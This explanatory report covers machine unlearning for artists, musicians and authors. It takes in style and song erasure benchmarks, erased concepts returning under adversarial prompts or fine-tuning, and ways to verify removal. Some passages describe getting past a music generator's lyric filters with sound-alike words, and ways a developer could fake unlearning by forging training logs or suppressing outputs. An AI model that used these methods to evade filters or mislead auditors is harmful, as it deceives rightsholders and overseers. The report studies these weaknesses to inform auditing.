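UnlearnCanvas is mainly a benchmark for whole styles. Its makers used a photo-editing service to turn photographs of 20 kinds of object into 60 artistic styles, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results, and erased one style or object at a time with nine methods. A classifier then judged the generated pictures. These are four of the methods, with results for erasing styles:

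| Method | Erased style no longer recognised | Other styles still correct | Objects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 98.6% | 81.0% | 94.0% |
| UCE | 98.4% | 60.2% | 47.7% |
| SalUn | 86.3% | 90.4% | 95.1% |
| Concept ablation | 60.8% | 96.0% | 92.7% |

ESD and UCE removed styles equally well, but fewer than half of the pictures showed the right object after UCE. A ruined picture counts as a success in the first column because the classifier doesn't recognise the erased style in it.

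These styles are also easier to judge than a real artist's. The classifier recognised 98% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion made in the benchmark's own styles. When the researchers trained a generator and a classifier on real paintings from WikiArt, the classifier got only 56.7% of the generated pictures right. Among later studies, *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) used GPT-5 to judge whether a picture still looked like the artist's work, and many others rely on CLIP, software that scores how well a picture matches a text. *Unlearn in Context* (2026) warns that CLIP can misjudge erasure, because a picture that keeps the subject but loses the style may score higher than one that loses the subject but keeps some of the style.

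Erasing one painter from an image generator can also weaken its imitations of others. In a test reported in *GRACE* (2026), erasing Van Gogh with ESD lowered the CLIP score for prompts naming him by 6.5 points, from 28.4 to 21.9. The scores also fell by 3.0 points for Monet, 2.6 for Picasso and 2.0 for Rembrandt, but by only 0.3 for general prompts.

Newer methods do much less damage. The usual measure is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a statistical distance between two sets of pictures. In the *GRACE* test, the other three painters all had FIDs above 90 after ESD erased Van Gogh. The method in *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) kept Picasso, Monet, Warhol and Caravaggio between 2.4 and 8.6. The tests differ in their details, but hardly enough to explain a tenfold gap. *HOSE* (November 2026) still describes washed-out colours and distorted shapes as frequent results of other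 methods.

A developer that received many requests would have to erase many artists at once. On a test set of 200 artists in *EraseAnything++* (2026), a version of ESD scored 20.9 on the styles it was meant to erase and 21.2 on those it was meant to keep, so it damaged both about equally. Mass concept erasure (MACE, 2024) scored 22.6 and 28.6, and the paper's own method scored 20.7 and 27.3. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) erased 100 artists while trying to keep another 100, and also checked the model's ordinary pictures. On those, UCE had an FID of 77.7, which the paper treats as severe degradation, while MACE had 12.7.

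Researchers often test erasure on celebrities as well, but those results may not apply to artists. Zhang, Zhang and Liu took models that had successfully erased a concept and copied their 16 cross-attention layers, one at a time, into the original model to measure how much of the erasure each layer transferred. The most important layer accounted for 72% of the effect for celebrities, 26% for objects and 21% for artists' styles, so a style is spread over much more of the model than a face is.

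They also measured damage to 24 other concepts, divided equally among those closely, moderately and distantly related to the target. An even spread would put 33% of the damage in each group. After erasing a style, 34.5% fell on close relatives and 32.5% on distant ones, compared with 39.4% and 29.4% after erasing an object. The difference between styles and objects is modest, but it suggests that preserving a short list of similar painters won't protect everyone the edit affects. Their own method is output suppression, since it leaves the weights alone and suppresses the style during generation.

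Van Gogh is the standard test case, but he poorly represents the people who would ask for removal. He died in 1890, his paintings are out of copyright, and about 213,000 training images are associated with him. On FLUX.1, a newer model, all five methods compared in *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) suppressed his style almost completely, and a classifier recognised it in at most 8% of pictures. The style of a living artist such as Kelly McKernan is harder to remove. *Unlearn in Context* found that automatically written prompts may not evoke McKernan's style strongly enough for some methods to erase it well. If a generator imitates an artist only some of the time, the erasure could be partial without anyone noticing.

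### Whether an erased style comes back

Erasure is much less reliable when people try to get around it. In the UnlearnCanvas tests, specially constructed prompts brought every method's erasure success rate below 60%, and UCE's below 50%. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Concept Escapes the Audit* that most methods act where the text enters the model. They bypassed the text, probed the part of the model that removes the noise, and could still recover erased concepts. Researchers have similarly recovered answers from language models that seemed to block them only in the last layers. Deng, Li and colleagues' own method targets those internal traces. On three models, including Flux, attacks on it succeeded about a fifth as often as attacks on the strongest earlier method.

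A style can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then trained it further on pictures of other celebrities, as a company might to improve its product. They did the same with Iron Man and other fictional characters. The table gives the share of pictures in which software recognised the erased person or character:

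| Method | Celebrities, after erasure | Celebrities, after further training | Iron Man, after erasure | Iron Man, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% | 95.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0% | 69.3% | 0% | 36.7% |
| MACE | 4.2% | 39.1% | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| UCE | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |

UCE held up best, but it also badly damaged other pictures in the style benchmarks. Several methods, including UCE, sometimes produced an erased object when the prompt asked for something else, such as a car in a picture of an aeroplane. Suriyakumar and colleagues analysed a simplified model and concluded that what the edit removed will inevitably return to some extent if the new training overlaps with it at all.

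The earlier tests didn't include artists, and a style's wider spread through the model could make it easier or harder to restore. But UnlearnCanvas found that erased styles can also return. When it erased six styles one after another, later erasures partly revived earlier ones. A developer might therefore remove one illustrator's style, then partly restore it by honouring someone else's request. Repeated erasure also damaged other abilities. After the second request, the accuracy of one method, UCE, on everything it should have kept fell from 81% to 29%.

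If the developer releases the weights, the edit can also reveal which artists asked for removal. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (2026) identified erased styles from the changes in the weights with 100% accuracy in nearly every test, including with 20 styles erased together. The lowest accuracy was 92%, for ESD with ten styles. Artists who want to keep their objections private should know this before they ask.

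### Removing a song

Musicians have far less research to rely on. In *No Encore*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first unlearning experiment on a text-to-music model. They tried to remove about 500 tracks, taken from the stock-music library Pond5, from the small version of MusicGen, which Meta trained on 20,000 hours of licensed music. They tested two methods, gradient ascent and training the model to produce random music when given the tracks' descriptions.

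They measured quality by Fréchet audio distance, which compares generated music with real music as FID compares images. On the tracks to be removed, the distance rose by about 16% under both methods, from 3.33 to 3.87 and 3.88. On other music it roughly doubled, from 4.91 to 9.46 and 9.93. Both methods therefore harmed other music more than the music they were meant to remove. By another measure, the generated music matched the removed tracks in broad type, such as pop, as closely as before.

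Other methods might work better, since neither of these used a retention term, and gradient ascent without one damages language models too. The measurements cover sound quality, broad type and fit with the description, but not whether the model can still produce a song's melody, which a songwriter would most want to know. A model could score badly on all three and still produce it. Kim and colleagues conclude that existing methods do not work when applied directly to music, and that musicians and copyright experts need to help decide which features a model should lose.

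Developers rarely check what their music models have memorised. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) names one major release, YuE, as an exception. It reports that users can get past the lyric filters of commercial song generators by replacing words with others that sound alike, because the models connect the sounds to memorised songs. Users may be able to get past Suno's block on copyrighted lyrics, which Suno cited in its defence against GEMA, in the same way.

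Singers face a further problem because some speech generators can copy a voice from a short recording, even if they never trained on it. *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard* (2026) suggests that leaving a speaker out of the training data may not be enough. It proposes a system that compares each request with stored profiles of people who have opted out and steers the output away from their voices. The company would have to keep a voice profile of everyone who opted out. An earlier paper on the same task, *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), describes research on unlearning personal information in audio as very limited.

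#### Whose song it is

A novel usually has one author, but a recorded song belongs to several people. The composer and lyricist have rights in the song, the producer or record label in the recording, and the singer and session musicians in their performances. Each of them would define the forget set differently:

- A composer who withdraws a song needs the developer to find every recording of it, including covers and live versions that belong to other labels.
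- A label that withdraws its recording leaves those covers in the training data, and the melody with them.
- A session drummer who withdraws takes out parts of hundreds of songs by other people, most of whom may be happy to stay.

Moral rights belong to authors and, in many countries, performers. A record label normally has none, although it often signs the AI licence. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, raised this issue while preparing for contract talks with Universal, Sony, Warner and Disney's Hollywood Records. According to The Trichordist's *Human Made, Human Paid*, the union wants musicians to have the right to approve or refuse AI uses of their performances and to share in the fees. The article argues that owning a recording does not give a label the performer's right to control her identity, which matters when a generator can imitate her phrasing or tone. A singer might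 therefore object to a generator that her label has fully licensed.

### Promises to take the music out later

AI companies can reassure hesitant musicians by promising to remove their music if they change their minds. Chris Castle, who runs the website MusicTechPolicy, launched the Machine Unlearning Research Hub in August 2026 to help musicians assess that promise. The hub collects computer science, audio research and policy analysis on unlearning. *Can AI Unlearn Music?* (Houghton, 2026) quotes Castle's main argument that a contractual promise to leave works out of future training does not prove that an existing model has forgotten them.

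The Trichordist, which published a guide to the hub, acknowledges that some methods reduce a model's reliance on particular data, but finds no widely accepted way to guarantee that a large music model has lost every trace of a recording. It suggests that musicians ask how their music would be removed in three years, whether the company will keep it in a separate training set, who has tested the removal process and who will pay for it, but it doesn't tell them to refuse all licences. Houghton goes further and advises musicians never to give permission in exchange for a promise of deletion.

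The evidence supports Castle on models that developers have already trained in the ordinary way. But advice against any promise of removal goes a little too far, because a developer that trained on licensed songs last, or in a separate module, could keep such a promise exactly. The question about separate training sets is the most useful on the list because the answer would show which developers these are before anyone signs.

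Hirundo, an Israeli company that sells unlearning software, disagrees with the sceptics. In *Machine Unlearning/Making AI Forget*, its chief executive, Luria (2025), told a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting that the company's product removes data from trained models for a fraction of the cost of retraining, without "collateral damage". His outline gives no measurements. In Global News' *The scramble is on to help unscramble the mess*, he applies the idea to music and argues that unlearning offers a middle way between shutting a model down and ignoring violations.

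In March 2026, Hirundo published results showing a 90.8% reduction in successful prompt injections, which are hidden instructions that hijack a model, on Google's Gemma 3, and a 53% reduction in bias on Llama 3.1 8B, with little change in general ability. The edits took 17 minutes. These benchmarks measure how language models behave, which can be changed without removing any particular training data. None of the results involve a song, picture or book.

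Other companies sell tools for tracing outputs to training data. Musical AI says it can determine which training materials influenced an output, and by what percentage, and can help artists take down their works. Sureel makes a similar claim about tracing, and Warner Music bought it in June 2026, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Warner Music Group acquires Sureel AI*. Tracing could help divide licence fees and help labels decide which songs to withdraw. Precise percentages are hard to reconcile with the MIT finding that removing one artist often leaves a generated picture essentially unchanged. That study covered images, though, and a memorised chorus should be much easier to trace.

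## How removal could be verified

If a developer tells the novelist it has removed her books, she can't verify this by talking to its chatbot. If the chatbot doesn't recite her work, the books may be gone, but a filter may be blocking the text, or the model may never have memorised enough to recite. Verifying removal means establishing that the developer trained the model on her books, that it then did something capable of removing their influence, and that customers now use the resulting model instead of the old one.

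How much anyone can verify depends on their access. The novelist can type prompts, and some services show her the probability the model gave each token. An auditor inside the company could compare the model before and after the edit, read the training records or rerun part of the training. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, divides them into behavioural methods, which roughly means those that test what the model does, and parametric methods, which examine its weights. Both kinds need to catch a developer that lies and an honest developer that wrongly believes its unlearning method worked. Given the evidence on approximate unlearning, an honest mistake is at least as likely as a lie.

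### Finding out that a model trained on a work

The novelist knows that the developer has the 20 files her publisher sent, but not whether it also scraped pirated copies. A writer who never signed a licence usually doesn't know what the developer has. In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Kochetkov describes this summary as rightsholders' only routine source of information, and says it suits regulators better than authors.

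The European Commission's template for training data summaries has developers name large public datasets and the web domains that supplied the most content, but not list individual works. If a summary names Books3, a novelist can look for her novels in a copy of that dataset. If it names a pirate site, she learns that the developer took content from the site, but not whether her novels were included. Developers whose models were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

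Two American bills would go further. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners subpoena a developer's records to find out whether it used their work, and the CLEAR Act would require notice for each work. Both were still proposals in June 2026, when Kochetkov's collection of documents ends. They would help copyright owners, including most novelists, but not the many authors who have signed their copyright over to a publisher, label or studio. They would also reveal only whether a work was used in training, not how much of it the model kept. British law doesn't require developers to disclose the works they used, and developers there can withhold anything that would compromise their trade secrets.

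Developers occasionally admit that they cannot remove content from a trained model. Kochetkov cites a French competition decision in which Google stated that its opt-out for publishers applied only to the future, and that sites it had already used "cannot be removed from the corresponding models".

### What a membership test can prove

Without disclosure, an author has to get the evidence from the model itself. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) gave the best-known test its usual form, in which someone who has a record and can query a model tries to determine whether the model was trained on that record. The researchers trained a second model to recognise how the first behaves on records it was trained on and on records it wasn't. They found that models built with Google's and Amazon's commercial services could be vulnerable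 to this attack.

Tests of whether a language model trained on a text usually rely on the loss, which tends to be lower on text the model trained on. But it is hard to know how low the loss would have been without that training. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that no such test can give convincing evidence against a commercial model. A judge would need to know how often the test gives a positive result when the developer never used the work, and measuring that requires models trained without the work, which outsiders can't train.

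Researchers have tried to test whether a model trained on a work by comparing the work with text published after training ended. But newer text mentions newer events, so the model predicts it less well whether or not it trained on the work. Unpublished drafts of the work make a better comparison, but publication can also skew the result. Zhang, Das and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked her hero's name at random and could equally have chosen Leo Osborne. Even if a developer removed every excerpt of the novels from the training data, the model would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter" than to "Leo Osborne", because encyclopedia pages, reviews and fan sites all use the name. A test comparing versions of the novels with each name would then wrongly indicate that the model trained on the books.

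Developers can exploit these weaknesses. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that the tests often flag items that merely resemble something in the training data, and showed how a developer could use those mistakes to discredit an auditor in front of a judge. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) describes how a developer can produce evidence against a particular claim after it is made. The developer has a real defence if the similar item in the training data is a fan's imitation, but if it is another edition of the same novel, the author will hardly care which edition the developer used.

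Gulati and Wunder found a related problem with books. They measured their membership test by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random record from one group above a random record from another, so 0.5 means it doesn't distinguish the groups. Before judging any unlearning method, they applied the test to models retrained without the deleted records, where a sound test should score close to 0.5. The test did so for scientific papers, but for book excerpts the AUC was 0.257 with one model and fell as low as 0.122, so the test would have rejected a perfect deletion.

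The likely reason is that the models had already been trained on the deleted excerpts before the researchers fine-tuned them, while the comparison excerpts came from books that probably weren't in the original training data. When Gulati and Wunder drew the comparison excerpts from the same pool as the deleted ones, the figure rose from 0.257 to 0.523. They made this correction afterwards and for only one model, but the same problem could easily affect the novelist. If the developer scraped pirated copies of her novels for the main training run and used her licensed files for fine-tuning, the model would still show signs of having trained on her novels even after the licensed files were perfectly removed.

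Even a test with known error rates can mislead someone who uses it to search a large catalogue. Suppose a test catches 30% of the works a model trained on and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a collecting society runs it on 10,100 songs, 100 of which the model trained on, it will flag 30 of those 100 and 500 of the other 10,000, so about 94% of the flags will be wrong. Gulati and Wunder adjust their own detectors' results for the same ratio of one trained-on work to a hundred others.

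### Markers planted before publication

An author can do without a reference model if she prepares before publishing. She picks a string at random from a long list of candidates and hides it in her text. Later she checks how the model ranks that string against the others on the list. If the model never trained on it, its rank is random, so the chance of it landing in the top $k$ of $N$ candidates is at most $k/N$. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of it ranking first is at most 1 in 1,000.

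Zhang, Das and colleagues give the example of a news publisher that adds a random nine-digit number to each article, perhaps in the page's code, where readers won't see it. The number has to be meaningless, because anything readers noticed and discussed would spread to other pages, as the name "Harry Potter" did.

A novelist could put such a number in her ebook files. It would appear in pirated copies of the ebook but not in scans of the printed book, and a developer's cleaning software might remove it, deliberately or not. Models mostly memorise text that appears many times in their training data, so a number that occurs once in a trillion tokens will usually leave no measurable trace. She also can't add one to the 20 books the model has already trained on.

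A watermark spreads the signal over the whole text. Software uses a secret key to divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and slightly favours the green ones. Zhang, Das and colleagues cite research that could detect training on watermarked text even when it made up only 5% of the training data. Watermarking might suit a news agency, and an invisible image watermark could suit an illustrator. A novelist would have to let software choose some of her words, which is a lot to ask of someone who cares about the integrity of her work.

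Data owners can also use markers to test removal. In research on image classifiers, an owner plants pictures with a small added pattern and a false label, asks the developer to delete them, and checks whether the pattern still triggers the false label. But a developer that spots the marker could remove only that and keep everything else the owner sent.

### From a test result to a bound

A developer that offers certified removal promises a value of $\varepsilon$, which limits how differently the edited model and the reference model can behave. An auditor can use a membership test to check the promise. Let $T$ in the definition be the set of models that the test flags as having trained on the novelist's books. The true-positive rate, TPR, is the probability that it flags an edited model, and the false-positive rate, FPR, is the probability that it flags a reference model. The definition then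 requires

$$\text{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\text{FPR} + \delta, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge \ln\frac{\text{TPR} - \delta}{\text{FPR}}.$$

If the test flags 30% of edited models and 5% of reference models, and $\delta$ is close to zero, then $\varepsilon$ is at least $\ln(0.30/0.05) = \ln 6$, or about 1.8. A developer that had promised an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 would have broken that promise, because an $\varepsilon$ of 0.5 allows the test to flag at most 8.2% of edited models.

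Those rates are estimates. If each came from 100 models, the usual 95% margins of error would put the first as low as 21% and the second as high as 11%, and the auditor could defend a bound of only about 0.6. With 1,000 models of each kind, the bound would be about 1.4.

This audit can show that removal fell short, but it can't really confirm that removal succeeded. If the test flags 5% of both kinds of model, the lower bound on $\varepsilon$ is $\ln 1$, or zero, which means only that this particular test found no difference. The real $\varepsilon$ could be zero or 50. Sarmasarkar and colleagues loosened the settings of Koloskova and colleagues' noise-based method until it guaranteed only that $\varepsilon$ was at most 100,000, which is effectively no guarantee, and their audit still returned a bound of about zero. The method may remove far more than its proof guarantees, or the test may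 have been too weak to detect what remained. On a very simple model with a guaranteed $\varepsilon$ of 100, their two audits returned bounds of only about 1 and 2.3.

An audit's result also depends on the data. The bound for gradient ascent was 0.17 on Shakespeare's text and 79.5 on small photographs, so an auditor who tested the method only on Shakespeare would have found nothing wrong.

Failing an audit is more informative than passing one. One audited method comes with a proof that doesn't extend to neural networks. The researchers applied the method to a neural network anyway and got a bound of 142.5. An auditor could use this approach to expose a developer that advertises a certificate when the conditions it depends on aren't met.

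This audit is too expensive for the novelist's own request. Every observation needs another round of training and unlearning, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues used up to several hundred rounds on small models. With ten rounds, a simpler audit they tried would have proved nothing even without mistakes. At $50 million a run, training 100 reference models would cost the developer $5 billion.

### Auditing the procedure

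Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that inspecting a model's weights cannot, even in principle, show whether it was trained on a given passage. A training step averages the pulls of the passages in a small batch and moves the weights accordingly. Suppose three passages, the last of them the novelist's, pull one weight by 2, 4 and 9, for an average of 5. Three other passages with pulls of 3, 5 and 7 also average 5 and would move the weight by the same amount. The same weights can therefore result from training with or without her passage.

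"On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning" concludes that unlearning is well defined only as a procedure. It argues that a developer can't prove removal by comparing its edited weights with a reference model, because in some cases it could have left the model unchanged and still met a definition based on that comparison.

This goes a bit far as a point about definitions, because the definition of exact unlearning compares how probable each result is, and weights that *could* arise without a book may still be extremely unlikely to. Nobody would expect a model trained without any copy of the first Harry Potter novel to recite 96% of it. Thudi and colleagues reply that a developer could choose its batches to make the probabilities match, but then it is no longer training in the ordinary way. Their argument is much stronger for diffuse influence, which is most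 of what the novelist wants removed, because models trained with and without a given book are so alike that an auditor could learn almost nothing from their weights.

#### Training logs

The obvious way to audit a procedure is for the developer to log the weights, batch and settings at each step. A verifier then reruns some of the steps and checks that the results match the recorded weights to within a small tolerance. Jia and colleagues proposed such logs to help companies prove that they had trained a model themselves, since a thief who stole the finished weights would have no log.

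A company that wanted to fake unlearning would already own the genuine training log. It would only have to rewrite the steps that contain the novelist's passages, replacing each batch with one that changes the weights almost identically. Thudi and colleagues compare this to someone who builds a castle from borrowed Lego bricks, then edits a few photographs to make it look as though one friend's bricks were never used.

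Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, tested whether a careful verifier would notice a forgery. Rerunning an honest training step never gives exactly the same weights, because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, but in standard precision the differences were no larger than about one millionth. Forgeries that replaced a whole batch produced errors at least 10,000 times larger, so a verifier who first measured the normal differences would catch every such forgery.

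A forged log is harder to detect when fewer examples have to be replaced. When only one example in a large batch needed replacing, the error was sometimes within ten times the normal noise, and in the reduced-precision arithmetic that developers often use for large models, it could be about the same size as the noise. The check can also fail an honest developer. On one small model, rerunning a log on a different processor raised the normal error from about one hundred-millionth to as much as one millionth.

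These experiments used models of at most 5.7 million weights. Suppose the novelist's two million tokens form 2,000 passages, and each batch holds four million tokens, a plausible size for a large model. Most batches would contain none of her passages, and a batch with one would contain 3,999 by other people. Her share of that batch would be smaller than any Suliman and colleagues tested, so the forgery might well be indistinguishable from noise. A developer could also replace each page of her novel with the same page from another edition, which is the ideal substitute. If that edition were a pirated copy, the log would pass every check and list none of the 20 files.

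#### Cheating without a false log

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, found a way to deceive a verifier with an accurate training log. The developer retrains without the removed data, but at each step replaces the missing items with the most similar retained items. Rerunning the log reproduces the weights exactly because the log records the training that took place. Planted markers don't expose the deception either. On three sets of small images, a marker check accepted it at least 99.7% of the time, about as often as it accepted honest retraining.

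Although this technique passed the checks, it is less clear what a developer gains from it. It takes slightly longer than honest retraining, and in most of these tests it kept little that would give a developer a reason to cheat. On removed colour photographs, the original model scored 100 out of 100, the honestly retrained model scored 83.6, and the dishonestly retrained model scored 83.8 at best. One version did better on handwritten digits, scoring 98.2, compared with 96.4 for honest retraining and 99.5 for the original model.

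A second way to cheat is to rewrite the existing log instead of retraining. This saves a lot of computing, but the planted markers caught it almost every time, and it passes a rerun of the log only if the verifier tolerates errors of up to about 0.001. That tolerance is generous by the standards of Suliman and colleagues, although reduced precision alone produced errors of up to 0.0006 in their tests. The first method is hard to catch but saves no computing.

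#### Cryptographic proofs and secure hardware

A developer can make its records harder to rewrite by committing to them in advance. Before training, it publishes a hash of its dataset, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. Afterwards it supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows a verifier that a calculation ran correctly on the data behind that fingerprint without revealing the data. Zhang, Chen and colleagues credit Eisenhofer and colleagues with the first cryptographic definition of verifiable unlearning. *zkUnlearner* (2025) adds defences against substitute batches chosen by drawing many at random and keeping the closest, or by swapping each removed item for its nearest neighbour.

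Proving that a calculation was run correctly usually takes thousands of times more computing than the calculation itself, which rules out such proofs for a $50 million training run. Proving the developer's $1,000 edit in the novelist's case might cost a million dollars. The proof would show that the developer had correctly run a method such as NPO, but experiments on NPO suggest that this would leave much of the information in the model.

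Secure hardware takes less computation than a proof. Some processors have a sealed area that the machine's owner cannot look into or alter, and that signs a statement of which program ran on which data. Weng and colleagues built a scheme for verifying unlearning on Intel's version of this hardware. The verifier has to trust the chip maker instead of the developer, which would be an improvement for most authors. But neither a proof nor a sealed processor can show whether the dataset contains a second copy of an author's novel under another file name.

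### The audits proposed in 2026

Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, began by building a way to fake removal. When someone asks for particular pictures to be removed, the developer leaves the model unchanged and keeps a list of those pictures. When the system receives a listed picture, it returns the answer for a similar one the model never trained on. Audits that checked only the system's answers accepted these fakes about 97% of the time. A developer could do much the same with the novelist's passages, suppressing the output without removing anything from the model, and an auditor who tested only the exact passages in her request would never notice.

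In their own audit, the developer submits the original and the edited model, and the auditor runs both in software that exposes the internal representations. The auditor measures whether an input activates different parts of the model than before, how far its representation has moved, whether it has different neighbours, and whether it still fits in with similar items. The changes must be larger for the removed items than for comparable retained ones, and at least two of the four measures must agree. The audit was correct 94.9% to 98.9% of the time on average, depending on the type of request, and rejected more than 99% of attempts to cheat.

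These were image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories, and nobody has shown that the measures work for a novel removed from a large language model. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the developer submits the model it actually deploys. A dishonest developer could submit one model to the auditor and release another to the public.

Goel and colleagues also compare the two models' representations, and they did test language models. They estimate how much information about which texts were in the forget set remains in both models. Because the estimate is a minimum, a high figure is a reliable warning, but a low one doesn't show that the developer removed the information. They wrote the audit for developers checking their own work.

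Tiwary and colleagues want developers to give users evidence of deletion. The developer compares the probabilities that the original and edited models assign to each text, and the evidence is a wide gap for the removed texts and a narrow one for the rest. When an unlearning method leaves no such gap, they train the model further to create one, aiming to make removed text about 400 times less likely per token than before. Because the novelist's prose is mostly ordinary, a developer that followed this procedure would produce its evidence by moving the edited model away from the reference model.

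| Audit | What the auditor needs | Reported errors | Would it catch a dishonest developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarmasarkar and colleagues | Many fresh rounds of training and unlearning | At most a 5% chance of overstating the bound, but can miss almost anything | Only if the auditor runs the method itself |
| Gulati and Wunder | The fine-tuning data and retrained models as a control | The membership test rejected valid deletions on books | No, it relies on the developer's cooperation |
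| Zhou and colleagues | Both models, with their internal representations | 1% to 5% wrong verdicts on image classifiers | Usually, if it submits the model it deploys |
| Goel and colleagues | Both models' representations and the removed texts | Can understate what remains | Only if an outsider runs it |
| Tiwary and colleagues | Both models' token probabilities | Separates removed from retained text, by design | No, the developer computes the evidence |

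### One author and a closed model

Someone who can only type into a chatbot can't run any of these audits. The novelist's best evidence is still the model reciting her text, as GEMA showed in Munich. Before she sends her request, she should find prompts that produce her text, save the answers, and run the same prompts on a comparable book that the model could not have trained on. Afterwards she can repeat the prompts, rewording some in case the developer has blocked the originals. If the model still produces her passages, the removal failed. If it doesn't, a filter may be blocking them, and she has no test for the novels that the model never recited.

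An auditor needs access to the company's records to confirm that a removal succeeded. If the developer used an exact method, she searches the training data for the novels, including other editions, checks that the new training run left them out, and compares the fingerprint of the resulting weights with that of the model on the company's servers. If the developer had trained on the licensed books in the last slice of one shard, she could also repeat the retraining for about $98,000 and see whether the results match. If the developer only edited the finished weights, she can check for memorised passages with the filters off, but she can't certify that the books' influence has gone.

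Regulators are an obvious choice to audit removal, but they have little reason to do it. The Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, but according to the AI Act's preamble, it is not supposed to check training data for copyright work by work. Data protection authorities can inspect a company, but only over personal data. A court can appoint an expert who works under a confidentiality order, but the creator would have to sue first. Collecting societies have the staff, and GEMA's ran 338 prompts against Suno, but a developer could reasonably object to an auditor that is also trying to sell it a licence.

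A technical firm that both sides accept would probably be best placed to check the removal of licensed books. Many book contracts already let an author send an accountant to examine the publisher's sales records. An AI licence could similarly let an engineer examine the training records, provided the engineer keeps the company's secrets and reports only whether the books have been removed. The novelist would have to ask for this clause before signing, while the developer still wants something from her. She could split the fee with other authors who withdrew at the same time, because the engineer would be searching the same records for all of them.

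## What developers can offer when full removal is impractical

The novelist's licence has no clause letting an engineer inspect the training records. Her developer won't spend $50 million on retraining for one author, so it will probably offer her something cheaper. Whether she should accept depends on what she wants from removal. She may want the company to stop using her books, or she may want to be able to say truthfully that its product has nothing to do with her. Other creators object only to outputs that copy or garble their work, and some would drop the matter for a fair fee.

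### Filters and refusals

A filter is the quickest thing a developer can offer, and developers already rely on them. Suno, for example, blocks prompts that ask for a song in the likeness of a known artist or song, according to Axios' *Suno launches new AI music models with Warner, BMG* (2026). *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation* (Marino, Kurmanji and Lane, 2025) suggests that developers lean towards prompting and moderation to comply with copyright law because approximate unlearning isn't yet good enough. It doesn't count filters as unlearning.

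The French data protection authority, CNIL, has given the most detailed official guidance on when a filter is enough, although only for personal data. *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) allows a developer to filter outputs if retraining would be disproportionate and the developer can show that users can't get around the filter. CNIL weighs the cost of retraining against the harm to the person. If a public figure asks the developer of a large language model to erase him, the developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is so expensive and the model informs people properly about his public role. If an insurance model reveals how much a particular customer received for a claim, the developer must in principle find a solution. A novelist's request to remove published books looks more like the first case.

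CNIL prefers general rules to a blacklist of people who have objected, partly because gaps in a model's answers can reveal who is on the list. For books, a general rule would limit how much the model can quote from any title. The HarperCollins contract does this for the titles it covers, with a cap of 200 consecutive words. A cap that high would rarely block text from the novelist's books, because the little that the model can recite of them probably comes in scattered passages of about 40 words. A filter strict enough to catch those passages would also stop a critic from quoting a paragraph to discuss it.

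Refusals have a similar drawback. In *Forget Me Not?*, a law review article on unlearning and privacy, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad point out that filters miss new ways of asking and block lawful speech. A chatbot that refused to discuss her novels would be less useful to readers and students. The refusals would give her some protection against copied and distorted outputs, but her books would still influence everything else the model does.

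### Leaving the works out of the next model

Developers replace their models regularly, and leaving 20 books out of the next model's training data takes little work beyond finding every copy. They can then retire the old model, which ends the use of the books in their own products.

Developers can replace a model with one trained from scratch, as Suno has done on a large scale. When Suno settled Warner Music's lawsuit in November 2025, the companies' announcement, reprinted by Barchart as *Warner Music Group and Suno forge groundbreaking partnership*, promised that Suno would deprecate its existing models once it launched licensed ones in 2026. Less than ten months later, on 9 September 2026, Suno released the new generation, v6, and said it would retire the old models the same day. In Music Business Worldwide's *Suno launches v6 AI music models in partnership with WMG, BMG* (2026), Suno's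 chief product officer, Jack Brody, says the company trained v6 "entirely from scratch", without data from Universal or Sony, which are still suing it.

Suno's v6 may retain some influence from the company's older models, which were trained on recordings from YouTube. Suno generates two versions of each song and records which one the user prefers, and it says the user data behind v6 consists of these preferences, not audio that users uploaded. Because the older models made the songs users chose between, the preferences would carry a trace of the YouTube recordings, though only a faint one. The trace would be stronger if Suno also trained v6 on the generated songs, which its statement about uploads doesn't rule out. The Next Web's *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* adds that the company hasn't disclosed which catalogues it used or how much of them.

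Retiring a model also doesn't mean deleting it. Suno could keep the old weights on a disk, and under the Munich court's reasoning, the weights would still be a copy of any memorised song if the disk were in Germany. An artist who wants the weights deleted has to ask for that separately.

#### How long an author would wait

A developer can also collect removal requests and handle them in one training run. CNIL accepts this for personal data, with filters in the meantime, but a company normally has one month to respond to a request and can extend that by two months. Hutson and colleagues note that the GDPR sets no specific period for acting on withdrawn consent, and suggest that lawmakers might explicitly allow periodic updates.

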